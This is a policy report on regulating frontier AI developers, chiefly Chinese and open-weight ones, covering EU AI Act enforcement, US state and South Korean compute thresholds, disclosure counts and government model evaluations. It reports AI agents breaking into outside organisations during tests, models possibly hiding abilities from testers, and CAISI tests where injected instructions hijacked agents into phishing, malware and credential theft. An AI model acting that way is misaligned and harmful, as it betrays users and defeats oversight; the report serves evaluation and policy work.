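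The first of two sets of questions covered security, evaluations by outside experts and monitoring after release. The second covered copyright and training data and went to companies that had neither published the required summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Virkkunen later said the first set went to about ten companies and the second to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. Mondaq reports that the second set alone went to more than 30, but that is probably the total for both.

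In an interview that the German news agency dpa reported on 9 October, Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, which she did not name, had received binding requests (Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). The requests to the Chinese companies were the first known step against Chinese developers under a law written for general-purpose models, and went further than anything those developers had faced under the Seoul commitments.

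After that, the public record concerns American developers. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents after their agents broke into outside organisations during tests, but that the office found these insufficient. On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions. Virkkunen told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that they had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Brussels wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe and which models were responsible. On 4 December Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open proceedings against the two companies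 that month.

No comparable follow-up with a Chinese developer had become public by then. The most likely reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to serious incidents. If a Chinese developer had one in a private test, the Commission might never learn of it, because Chinese rules require developers to report it to the Chinese authorities but not to the public. Companies that disclose more can therefore face more enforcement, at least at first.

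The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic may also fail because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, it would also protect every other developer, even for the most dangerous experiments, until the resulting model goes on the market. China's Interim Measures have a similar gap for models that a company uses only internally. The Commission could argue that some duties apply before release. A provider must notify it of a model with systemic risk as soon as the company knows that training will cross the threshold, which may be long before release, and the code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life. But the duty to notify does not require a provider to contain an unreleased model.

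### Fines and bans for a company without an EU office

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have European offices and paying customers, so the Commission can collect a fine from them as it would from Mistral. Several Chinese developers are in a similar position. ByteDance runs TikTok from Dublin, Alibaba has data centres in Frankfurt and Xiaomi sells phones across the EU. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be large for these companies, but they would probably pay it to stay in the market.

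The Commission can fine DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai but may have trouble collecting the money. Courts in EU countries can enforce the decision against assets in the EU. Chinese courts have no obligation to enforce it, and the Berlin privacy commissioner gave up on fining DeepSeek for this reason. The Commission can't fine a developer's representative instead, because Article 101 provides for fines on providers, not on their representatives. A developer that ignores the law can also decline to appoint one.

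A market ban does not depend on the developer's assets. For a closed model, the Commission would need the developer, or the app stores and network operators, to cut off access. The Italian order against DeepSeek's website achieved little because nobody carried it out. For open weights, the Commission could press large hosting platforms to remove the files, but existing copies would remain. It is unclear whether a European company already running a copy would have to stop, since the Commission's power is over the provider.

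A ban would, however, deter customers such as banks and public bodies, which are unlikely to build on a model that the Commission has declared unsafe, even if they can still download it. It would also hurt the European companies that depend on the model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, Politico reported in October that a large German technology company had dropped Mistral in favour of Chinese open models. If more companies do the same, the Commission will find it harder to impose a ban.

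Open weights make models easier for the regulator to evaluate, because the AI Office needs the provider to grant access to a closed model. The Commission's Joint Research Centre is testing Chinese open-weight models on secure computers of its own, alongside American and European systems, without having asked the developers for anything. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also testing a couple. A Commission official told Politico that safety and security were not the main focus of the research centre's work, so these are not enforcement evaluations. But they show that the Commission could gather evidence about a Chinese open-weight model even if its developer did not respond to requests.

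It may not come to that. Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered the first requests, and she did not exclude the Chinese ones. But answering questions takes little effort, and DeepSeek's record suggests that regulators get less cooperation once they ask for expensive changes.

### The complaint of European developers

Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, opposed binding rules for models before the EU settled the text of the Act. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued that the law should regulate products that use AI, not the underlying models. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments took up much of this position and proposed codes of conduct for model developers instead of legal duties. The final Act still included binding rules for models, but it limits the heaviest duties to the largest models and contains the open-source exemption.

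In July 2025 Mensch joined the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, in asking for a two-year pause. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models. By then both Mistral and Aleph Alpha had signed the code. Aleph Alpha had less at stake than before because in 2024 it had shifted from competing with the largest models to helping customers use AI.

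European developers complain that the rules affect them most. A developer in Paris cannot withdraw from the EU, delay a release there or ignore the Commission, because its staff and assets are all in the EU. The fixed costs of compliance are also proportionally larger for a small company, and so is the maximum fine. That fine is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could lose up to 15% of it. Meanwhile, few of the duties apply to the efficient open models that Chinese competitors publish, and the Commission would have trouble punishing those companies if they broke the rest.

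This correctly describes who can be compelled, but it is less convincing about the burden so far. Foreign companies have the same duties and must also appoint a representative, and Mistral can use the open-source exemption on the same terms as DeepSeek. The companies facing proceedings are American. Compliance also hasn't visibly pushed Mistral to do more than its rivals, since by June 2026 it still had not published the policy it promised at Seoul.

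In November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell answered the complaint in an open letter to the EU's heads of government, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market, and they argue that this would benefit European companies. Presumably, they reason that if Mistral has to comply anyway, it gains when its foreign competitors also have to comply, whereas repealing the rules would save it some paperwork but would not make Chinese models worse or more expensive.

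That answer depends on whether the Commission can check what foreign developers tell it. The letter points out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and it calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use and test results. At present, if a developer in Paris reports training a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, the authorities can question its engineers and ask for its cloud bills, but they mostly have to trust a developer in Beijing that reports the same number.

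## 2025 to 2027: American state laws, South Korea's AI act and what their thresholds miss

California, New York, Illinois and South Korea have also passed laws on the most advanced models. All four laws use a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European Union's, and none exempts foreign companies. But the non-US models whose training compute outsiders can estimate are well below the threshold, so in practice these laws mostly affect American developers.

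### California's two tests

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which classifies developers by compute and revenue. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent companies, subsidiaries and companies under the same control, so Google DeepMind has to count Alphabet's revenue.

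Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, including details such as the model's intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a frontier safety policy, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The framework sets thresholds for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

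California has turned much of what companies promised in Seoul into a legal duty. A large developer that publishes no framework, or violates its own, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally, which China's Interim Measures do not regulate.

The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Suppose a foreign start-up with hardly any sales used investors' money to train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It would have to publish the short report and disclose incidents, but if it did neither, the attorney general could not seek a civil penalty under the act.

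### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger frontier model or its output, if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

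The distillation clause was the only part of these laws aimed at cheap models that come close to expensive ones in capability. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million, which would have been just above the clause's threshold. But the clause still might not have covered DeepSeek, because a regulator would have had to show that the model had learned from a frontier model's output, and the act applied only to companies that had spent a total of over $100 million on compute.

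The amendment removed the clause and the cost test. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the final version uses California's two tests, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature also dropped a requirement for independent audits and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

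New York also added a registration duty that California lacks. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays a share of the regulator's costs. The statement names the company's contacts and its owners, including anyone with 5% or more of a privately held company. Unlike the EU, New York does not require a foreign developer to appoint a local representative. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, a trivial sum for a company with $500 million in revenue.

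Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which has the same two tests and penalties as New York's law. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it goes further than the other two laws by requiring independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, and frameworks and annual audits from 1 January 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The developer then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with redactions.

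An audit would be especially useful for checking a foreign developer, whose claims an American state can hardly verify itself, but it would also be harder to carry out. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and take no copies. An auditor of a Chinese company might therefore have to work in China, where secrecy laws could limit what it can report to Illinois.

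State-owned laboratories may escape the New York and Illinois laws, which define a developer as a "person", a term that covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations. Abu Dhabi's TII, for example, could argue that it is not a person in this sense.

### Developers that only publish weights

All three American laws define deployment to include making a model available for others to copy. A developer that posts its weights for download has therefore deployed the model, even if it runs no app or API. That deployment may still fall outside a particular state's law.

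California's law has no clause on its territorial scope, and Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. California could argue that a developer in Paris deploys a model in California when it offers the weights to people there. The state would have a weaker case for regulating how the developer tests the model in Paris or uses it internally.

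New York's law is clearer because it applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state and does not specify who must operate them. If a bank in Manhattan runs a downloaded copy of a foreign developer's model, the model is operating in New York, so the law would cover the developer if it also met the size tests. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the limit to New York may help the law survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts how far states can burden trade beyond their borders.

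Illinois uses similar territorial language, but only for its disclosure statement. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that all three laws cover any developer whose models are accessible in these states, "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world". That reading of the territorial scope is reasonable, but it leaves out how many major developers fall below the compute threshold.

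A company that adapts a foreign model will rarely take on the original developer's duties. The definition of a frontier developer seems to require that the company itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, so an American firm that fine-tunes a Chinese model with a small fraction of that would not be covered. However, the laws add the compute for fine-tuning to that of the original training run, and Cooley advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether they are covered.

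Even a covered developer may have little to report after publishing a model's weights, because the duty to report an incident begins when the developer learns of it, and the developer cannot see how others use their copies of the model.

Enforcement would be difficult too. Each state's attorney general can sue for penalties, but a judgment would be hard to collect from a company with no American assets. None of the three laws provides for blocking a model or removing it from hosting platforms. The laws may also not last, because the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws.

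### South Korea's act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) described it as the first national law with safety requirements for high-performance AI. It was at most the first from a single country, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025.

The act expressly covers AI systems abroad if they affect users or markets in South Korea, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Operators of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP may have to manage risks throughout a system's life, protect users and report the results to the science ministry. The International Trade Administration, an American government agency that advises exporters, also lists the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights as criteria. If a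 system has to meet all these criteria, these duties may apply to fewer systems than the compute threshold alone would capture. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a similar combination of compute and risk criteria in the ministry's draft safety notice.

The government took the threshold from an American national security memorandum. In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that no model in South Korea or abroad yet met it, though the government expected some to do so soon. Models from Naver, LG and Samsung therefore fell below the threshold at first, which fits the ministry's description of the law as designed mainly to help the domestic industry grow.

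The act is more likely to affect foreign developers through its requirement for a domestic representative. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, an AI company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint one if it meets any of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year;
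- an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the previous year;
- a fine for breaching a corrective order under the act.

IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticizes these conditions for sparing all but the largest technology companies. That is true of the first condition, but the $6.6 million threshold is low for an AI company. Unless the government counts only sales in South Korea, developers as small as Moonshot or Cohere may well exceed it.

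It is less clear whether the act covers a developer that only publishes weights. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes an AI developer under the act as one that "develops and provides" AI. Posting weights could count as providing a model, as it does in the EU, particularly if Korean companies then build products on it. The ministry could instead decide that those companies are the ones providing AI to Korean users. If the developer is covered, it may need a representative even though its model is far below 10²⁶ FLOP, because the conditions above do not depend on compute.

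South Korea has some reason to expect cooperation, given how DeepSeek responded to its privacy case in 2025.

### Working through the thresholds

Training compute is usually approximated as 6 × active parameters × training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

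DeepSeek-V3, the model on which the company built R1, has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American and Korean threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for this training run is right, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP at the same price per FLOP would have cost about $170 million.

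Moonshot's technical report for Kimi K2.5 lists 32 billion active parameters and two training stages totaling about 30 trillion tokens. With these figures, the formula gives 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

For Mistral Large 4, which has 49 billion active parameters, the calculation can start from the thresholds instead:

10²⁵ / (6 × 49 × 10⁹) ≈ 34 × 10¹² tokens.

Mistral would need about 34 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold, slightly less than the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3-235B. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take 340 trillion, more than nine times what Alibaba used.

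OpenAI does not publish the figures needed for the formula, so the table uses Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. That estimate and the one for Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max are speculative.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | EU: above 10²⁵? | US states and South Korea: reaches 10²⁶? | Developer's revenue above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, China | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | no | no | uncertain |
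| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba, China | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | no | no | yes |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | no | no | uncertain |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | depends on tokens | above 34 trillion tokens | from 340 trillion tokens | uncertain |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba, China | about 1.5 × 10²⁵ | yes | no | yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI, United States | about 6.6 × 10²⁵ | yes | no | yes |

The revenue of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral is uncertain because they are private companies. DeepSeek also shares an owner with the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose revenue would count under the rule on affiliates. But the revenue test makes no difference for the models in the table, because a developer has to pass the compute test first. Alibaba is one of the largest companies in China, but neither of its models in the table would make it a frontier developer in California.

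GPT-5 also falls short of 10²⁶ FLOP on this estimate. OpenAI could still be a frontier developer under the American laws, because a company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above that threshold. OpenAI and its American competitors are the companies most likely to train such a model. To reach the threshold, Alibaba would need nearly seven times the estimated compute of Qwen3-Max.

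The thresholds therefore cover the developers that spend the most on computing power, which are not always those with the most dangerous models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to GPT-5 with a small fraction of the compute. Export controls widen this gap in coverage, because a developer short of chips has to find ways to get more capability from less compute. If it succeeds, it can approach the frontier while staying below the thresholds.

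### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. For reasoning models, this can take a lot of additional compute. The American laws count these later stages, so the figures for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 are best read as minimums.

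The omission matters more for the EU threshold than for the American one. If later training used about 70% as much compute as the first stage, Kimi K2.5's total would reach 10²⁵ FLOP. To reach 10²⁶, Moonshot would have had to use more than 16 times as much compute on the later stages as on the first, which is very unlikely. The formula is therefore good enough to show that these models are outside the American laws, but not to show which of them are below the EU threshold.

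If a developer trains a model on text generated by a larger model, the calculation also leaves out the larger model's training compute, although the new model benefits from it. New York's original distillation clause would have dealt with part of this problem.

### The case for size tests

California's legislature knowingly left some developers out of SB 53. In the bill's findings, it says it wants to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may then require more legislation.

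Under a compute test, a developer can calculate in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, so it has time to prepare a framework. A university or small company can usually tell at once that it is exempt, without paying for tests of dangerous capabilities. The revenue test limits the most expensive duties to companies that can afford them.

Size tests also make sense if their main purpose is early warning. In Epoch AI's record up to 2025, American models reached each new level of capability first, and their developers are the heaviest users of compute. Rules for these companies are likely to reveal a new danger when it first appears. They do much less to prevent harm a few months later, when a developer below the threshold releases a free, downloadable model with similar abilities.

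Thresholds are harder to check for foreign developers. Anyone can count an open-weight model's parameters from its files, but outsiders have to rely on the developer's figure for the number of training tokens. For a closed model such as Qwen3-Max, they usually have neither number. Revenue is easy to check for listed companies but difficult for private ones.

### Other ways to decide who is covered

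Some of the opposition to compute thresholds comes from people who want fewer duties. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report for the Washington think tank ITIF, Kim and Omar (2025) argue that South Korea's compute threshold, labelling rules and similar requirements add paperwork instead of making companies accountable. BSA, a trade association for software companies, asked the South Korean government not to base thresholds on cumulative compute alone. It also wanted companies to keep their safety documents private until the authorities investigate actual harm. This would be a poor way to oversee foreign developers in particular, because authorities have the most trouble obtaining documents from a company abroad when it has the most reason to withhold them.

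A more direct way to cover efficient developers is to define frontier models by what they can do, as the World Internet Conference's 2026 report does. A law could apply to any model that passes a set test of skill in cyberattacks or biology, however much it cost to train. DeepSeek and Moonshot would then have the same duties as OpenAI if their models had the same dangerous abilities. But developers wouldn't know in advance whether they were covered, and they would have an incentive to make their models do badly on the test. TC260 has warned that models may also hide their abilities from testers.

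Regulators could instead designate individual models, as the European Commission can already do for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. This lets them consider several kinds of evidence, so a developer could not exempt a model just by finding a way around one test. A regulator can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, but only after its public release, which designation could not undo.

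Legislators could also lower the compute threshold and rely on the revenue test to protect small companies. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cover every model in the table with a compute estimate. Alibaba would then have to publish a framework under California's law, if the law applies to it. DeepSeek and Moonshot would have at least the lighter duties, but would face no penalties for ignoring them if their revenue was below $500 million. The revenue test would then be the main gap in covering dangerous models from companies with few sales.

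By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favour another compute threshold over a capability test, even though a capability test would do more to cover efficient developers abroad.

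## September 2025 to autumn 2026: what Chinese developers disclose and what outside tests find

American state laws require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, but the Chinese models whose training compute outsiders can estimate fall below the laws' compute thresholds. China's assessments stay confidential. People outside China therefore have to judge how dangerous a Chinese model is from what its developer chooses to publish and what outside tests find.

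### A count of published test results

In October 2026 the Californian research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express, the firm found a published safety result for 31 of the models (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had one available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. For the remaining 13, the companies had apparently published something about safety but no specific result.

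The researchers read model cards (fact sheets that developers publish with a model), launch notes and technical reports. They looked for a figure or substantive finding about a named model on subjects such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy or dangerous capabilities. They did not count general statements that a company had trained or tested its model for safety.

A result for one version of a model did not count for its other versions either (Arab48, 2026). Developers often release a model in several sizes, so a company that publishes a safety result for its largest model and releases seven smaller versions the same day scores one out of eight, even though it has disclosed the result that matters most. The 3.6% is therefore a poor guide to how many leading models came with a safety result. SemiAnalysis itself warned against ranking companies by their percentages, because companies name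 and divide their versions differently.

The paper also found that, however one counts versions, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. These are the main subjects of the Seoul commitments and the EU's code.

The count covers only what companies disclose, so it cannot show whether they tested their models privately. Baptista makes the same point in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. DeepSeek says in a public document that it evaluates its models for safety, attacks them to find weaknesses and has internal systems for managing risk. These claims may be true, but outsiders cannot match them to a result for a particular model.

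The 3.6% alone does not show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, so they would probably do better than the Chinese companies in a count of leading models only. But American companies also release small and experimental models, and counting them all by the same rules might produce a low percentage too.

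### Grades for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index compares the two countries directly. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven reviewers graded each company in each area, and each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Country | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms |
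|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United Kingdom, American-owned | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
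| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American or American-owned developers average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Most of the difference comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and xAI average 0.99, not far above the Chinese average.

The institute used public documents and a survey, which Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer. Like the SemiAnalysis count, the index gives no credit for tests unknown outside the company. This probably explains part of the pattern in the last two columns. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, where the grade depends heavily on which tests a company reports. They did better on current harms, where the evidence includes safety benchmarks from Stanford University and other outsiders. Z.ai and Alibaba finished ahead of Meta and xAI in that category. The benchmarks are only part of that grade, though, which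 also covers areas such as privacy, watermarking and military use.

The index credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to behave in ways the company did not intend, and Z.ai with preparing for incidents. But the institute criticises all three Chinese companies for waiting for regulation, and describes leaving the risks of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

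Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, similarly found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Several people Asia Society spoke to argued that American restrictions on computing power can undermine safety. That is plausible, since a company short of chips has to take the compute for safety tests from training or from paying customers.

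Z.ai may be becoming an exception. In August, after the index had stopped collecting evidence, *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) reported that the company had released GLM-5.3 in stages and was making a "billion-dollar" bet on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The newsletter called these two of the most significant safety moves by any Chinese developer so far. Neither is the policy Z.ai promised at Seoul, but a staged release gives a developer time to notice problems before everyone has the model.

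### The American tests of DeepSeek

Outside testers don't need to rely on what a company discloses. The most active tester of Chinese models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results.

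CAISI published its first large comparison on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

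The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI built agents on the company's most secure model, an updated R1, and tried to divert them from the user's task with malicious instructions. These agents were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

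For an open-weight model, the hijacking result is arguably more important than the jailbreak result. Someone determined to misuse the model can remove its refusals anyway, but hijacking harms honest users, including companies that build products on the model and may not know about the weakness.

CAISI found a later Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, potentially more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. However, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models in the comparison, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks.

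### How far behind is DeepSeek V4?

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it trailed the American frontier by about eight months. The estimate uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and infers both the student's ability and the question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the probability of success is

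pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. Unlike a simple average, this method puts models and tasks on one scale, so it can compare models that attempted different tasks.

CAISI (2026) converts ability into points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by

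3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5,

so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek's own technical report puts V4 much closer to the frontier, at about the level of models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released two months earlier. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests, so neither side need have misreported anything. V4 scored between 96% and 97% on three mathematics benchmarks, nearly as high as GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek did not report results on PortBench. CAISI says it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, which is good protection against choosing tests that make a rival look bad.

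Private benchmarks also have an advantage as evidence because a developer cannot train a model on questions it has never seen, but outsiders cannot check those questions. CAISI partly made up for this by rerunning a public science benchmark on its own copy of V4. It reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the poor results elsewhere.

### Cyberattacks

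The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

These figures may be consistent with CAISI's finding that cyber tasks were among V4's weakest. V4 scored an estimated 32% on CAISI's benchmark of hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5, but the leading models have been improving so quickly at hacking that a large difference in score can amount to a lag of a few months. The British estimate also rests partly on narrow tasks, and Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, quotes the institute as finding a larger gap elsewhere in its tests.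 Clark suspects that open models look better on narrow tests than they are, because they generalise less well.

The two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together later that month. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets in turning each one into a working attack. The second is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

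| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities that led to running the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The American percentage comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers had the American models' safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do, while Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore does not show either side's safeguards to be better.

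Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. This capability is well short of the frontier, but many small companies have weakly defended systems.

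### Testing before and after release

The American government can test some American models before their public release. Tanner and colleagues list five companies that have agreements with CAISI for testing before deployment: OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026. All five are American or American-owned. The list doesn't include Mistral, Cohere or any developer from China, South Korea or the Gulf.

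An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second route, under which developers can voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. The only stated purpose of this access is to decide whether the model belongs in a classified category of "covered frontier models". Tanner and colleagues note that it is unclear whether CAISI's testers will be involved.

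Foreign governments therefore test Chinese models only after their developers have released them, though the delay has shortened. CAISI published its results for R1 eight months after the model became available to download. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of that model's release, and the assessment of Kimi K3 came out one week after launch.

Open weights make outside testing easier, including for the European Commission's researchers. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented chips with the developer's recommended settings. Alibaba's closed Qwen models are harder for foreign governments to examine, because Alibaba can change the model during a test or block the evaluator's account.

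Tests done after a model's release come too late for a recall, but they can still warn defenders. UK AISI writes that defenders "have a short window to prepare" before today's frontier cyber capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Because open models lag behind closed American ones, testing a closed model can help predict what open models will later be able to do. Software companies can use the months before an open model catches up to fix the vulnerabilities that models this capable find.

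The hijacking results also help customers. A bank that reads them can choose another model or keep its DeepSeek agent away from emails and passwords. Companies that host Chinese models can use the results to decide which filters to add.

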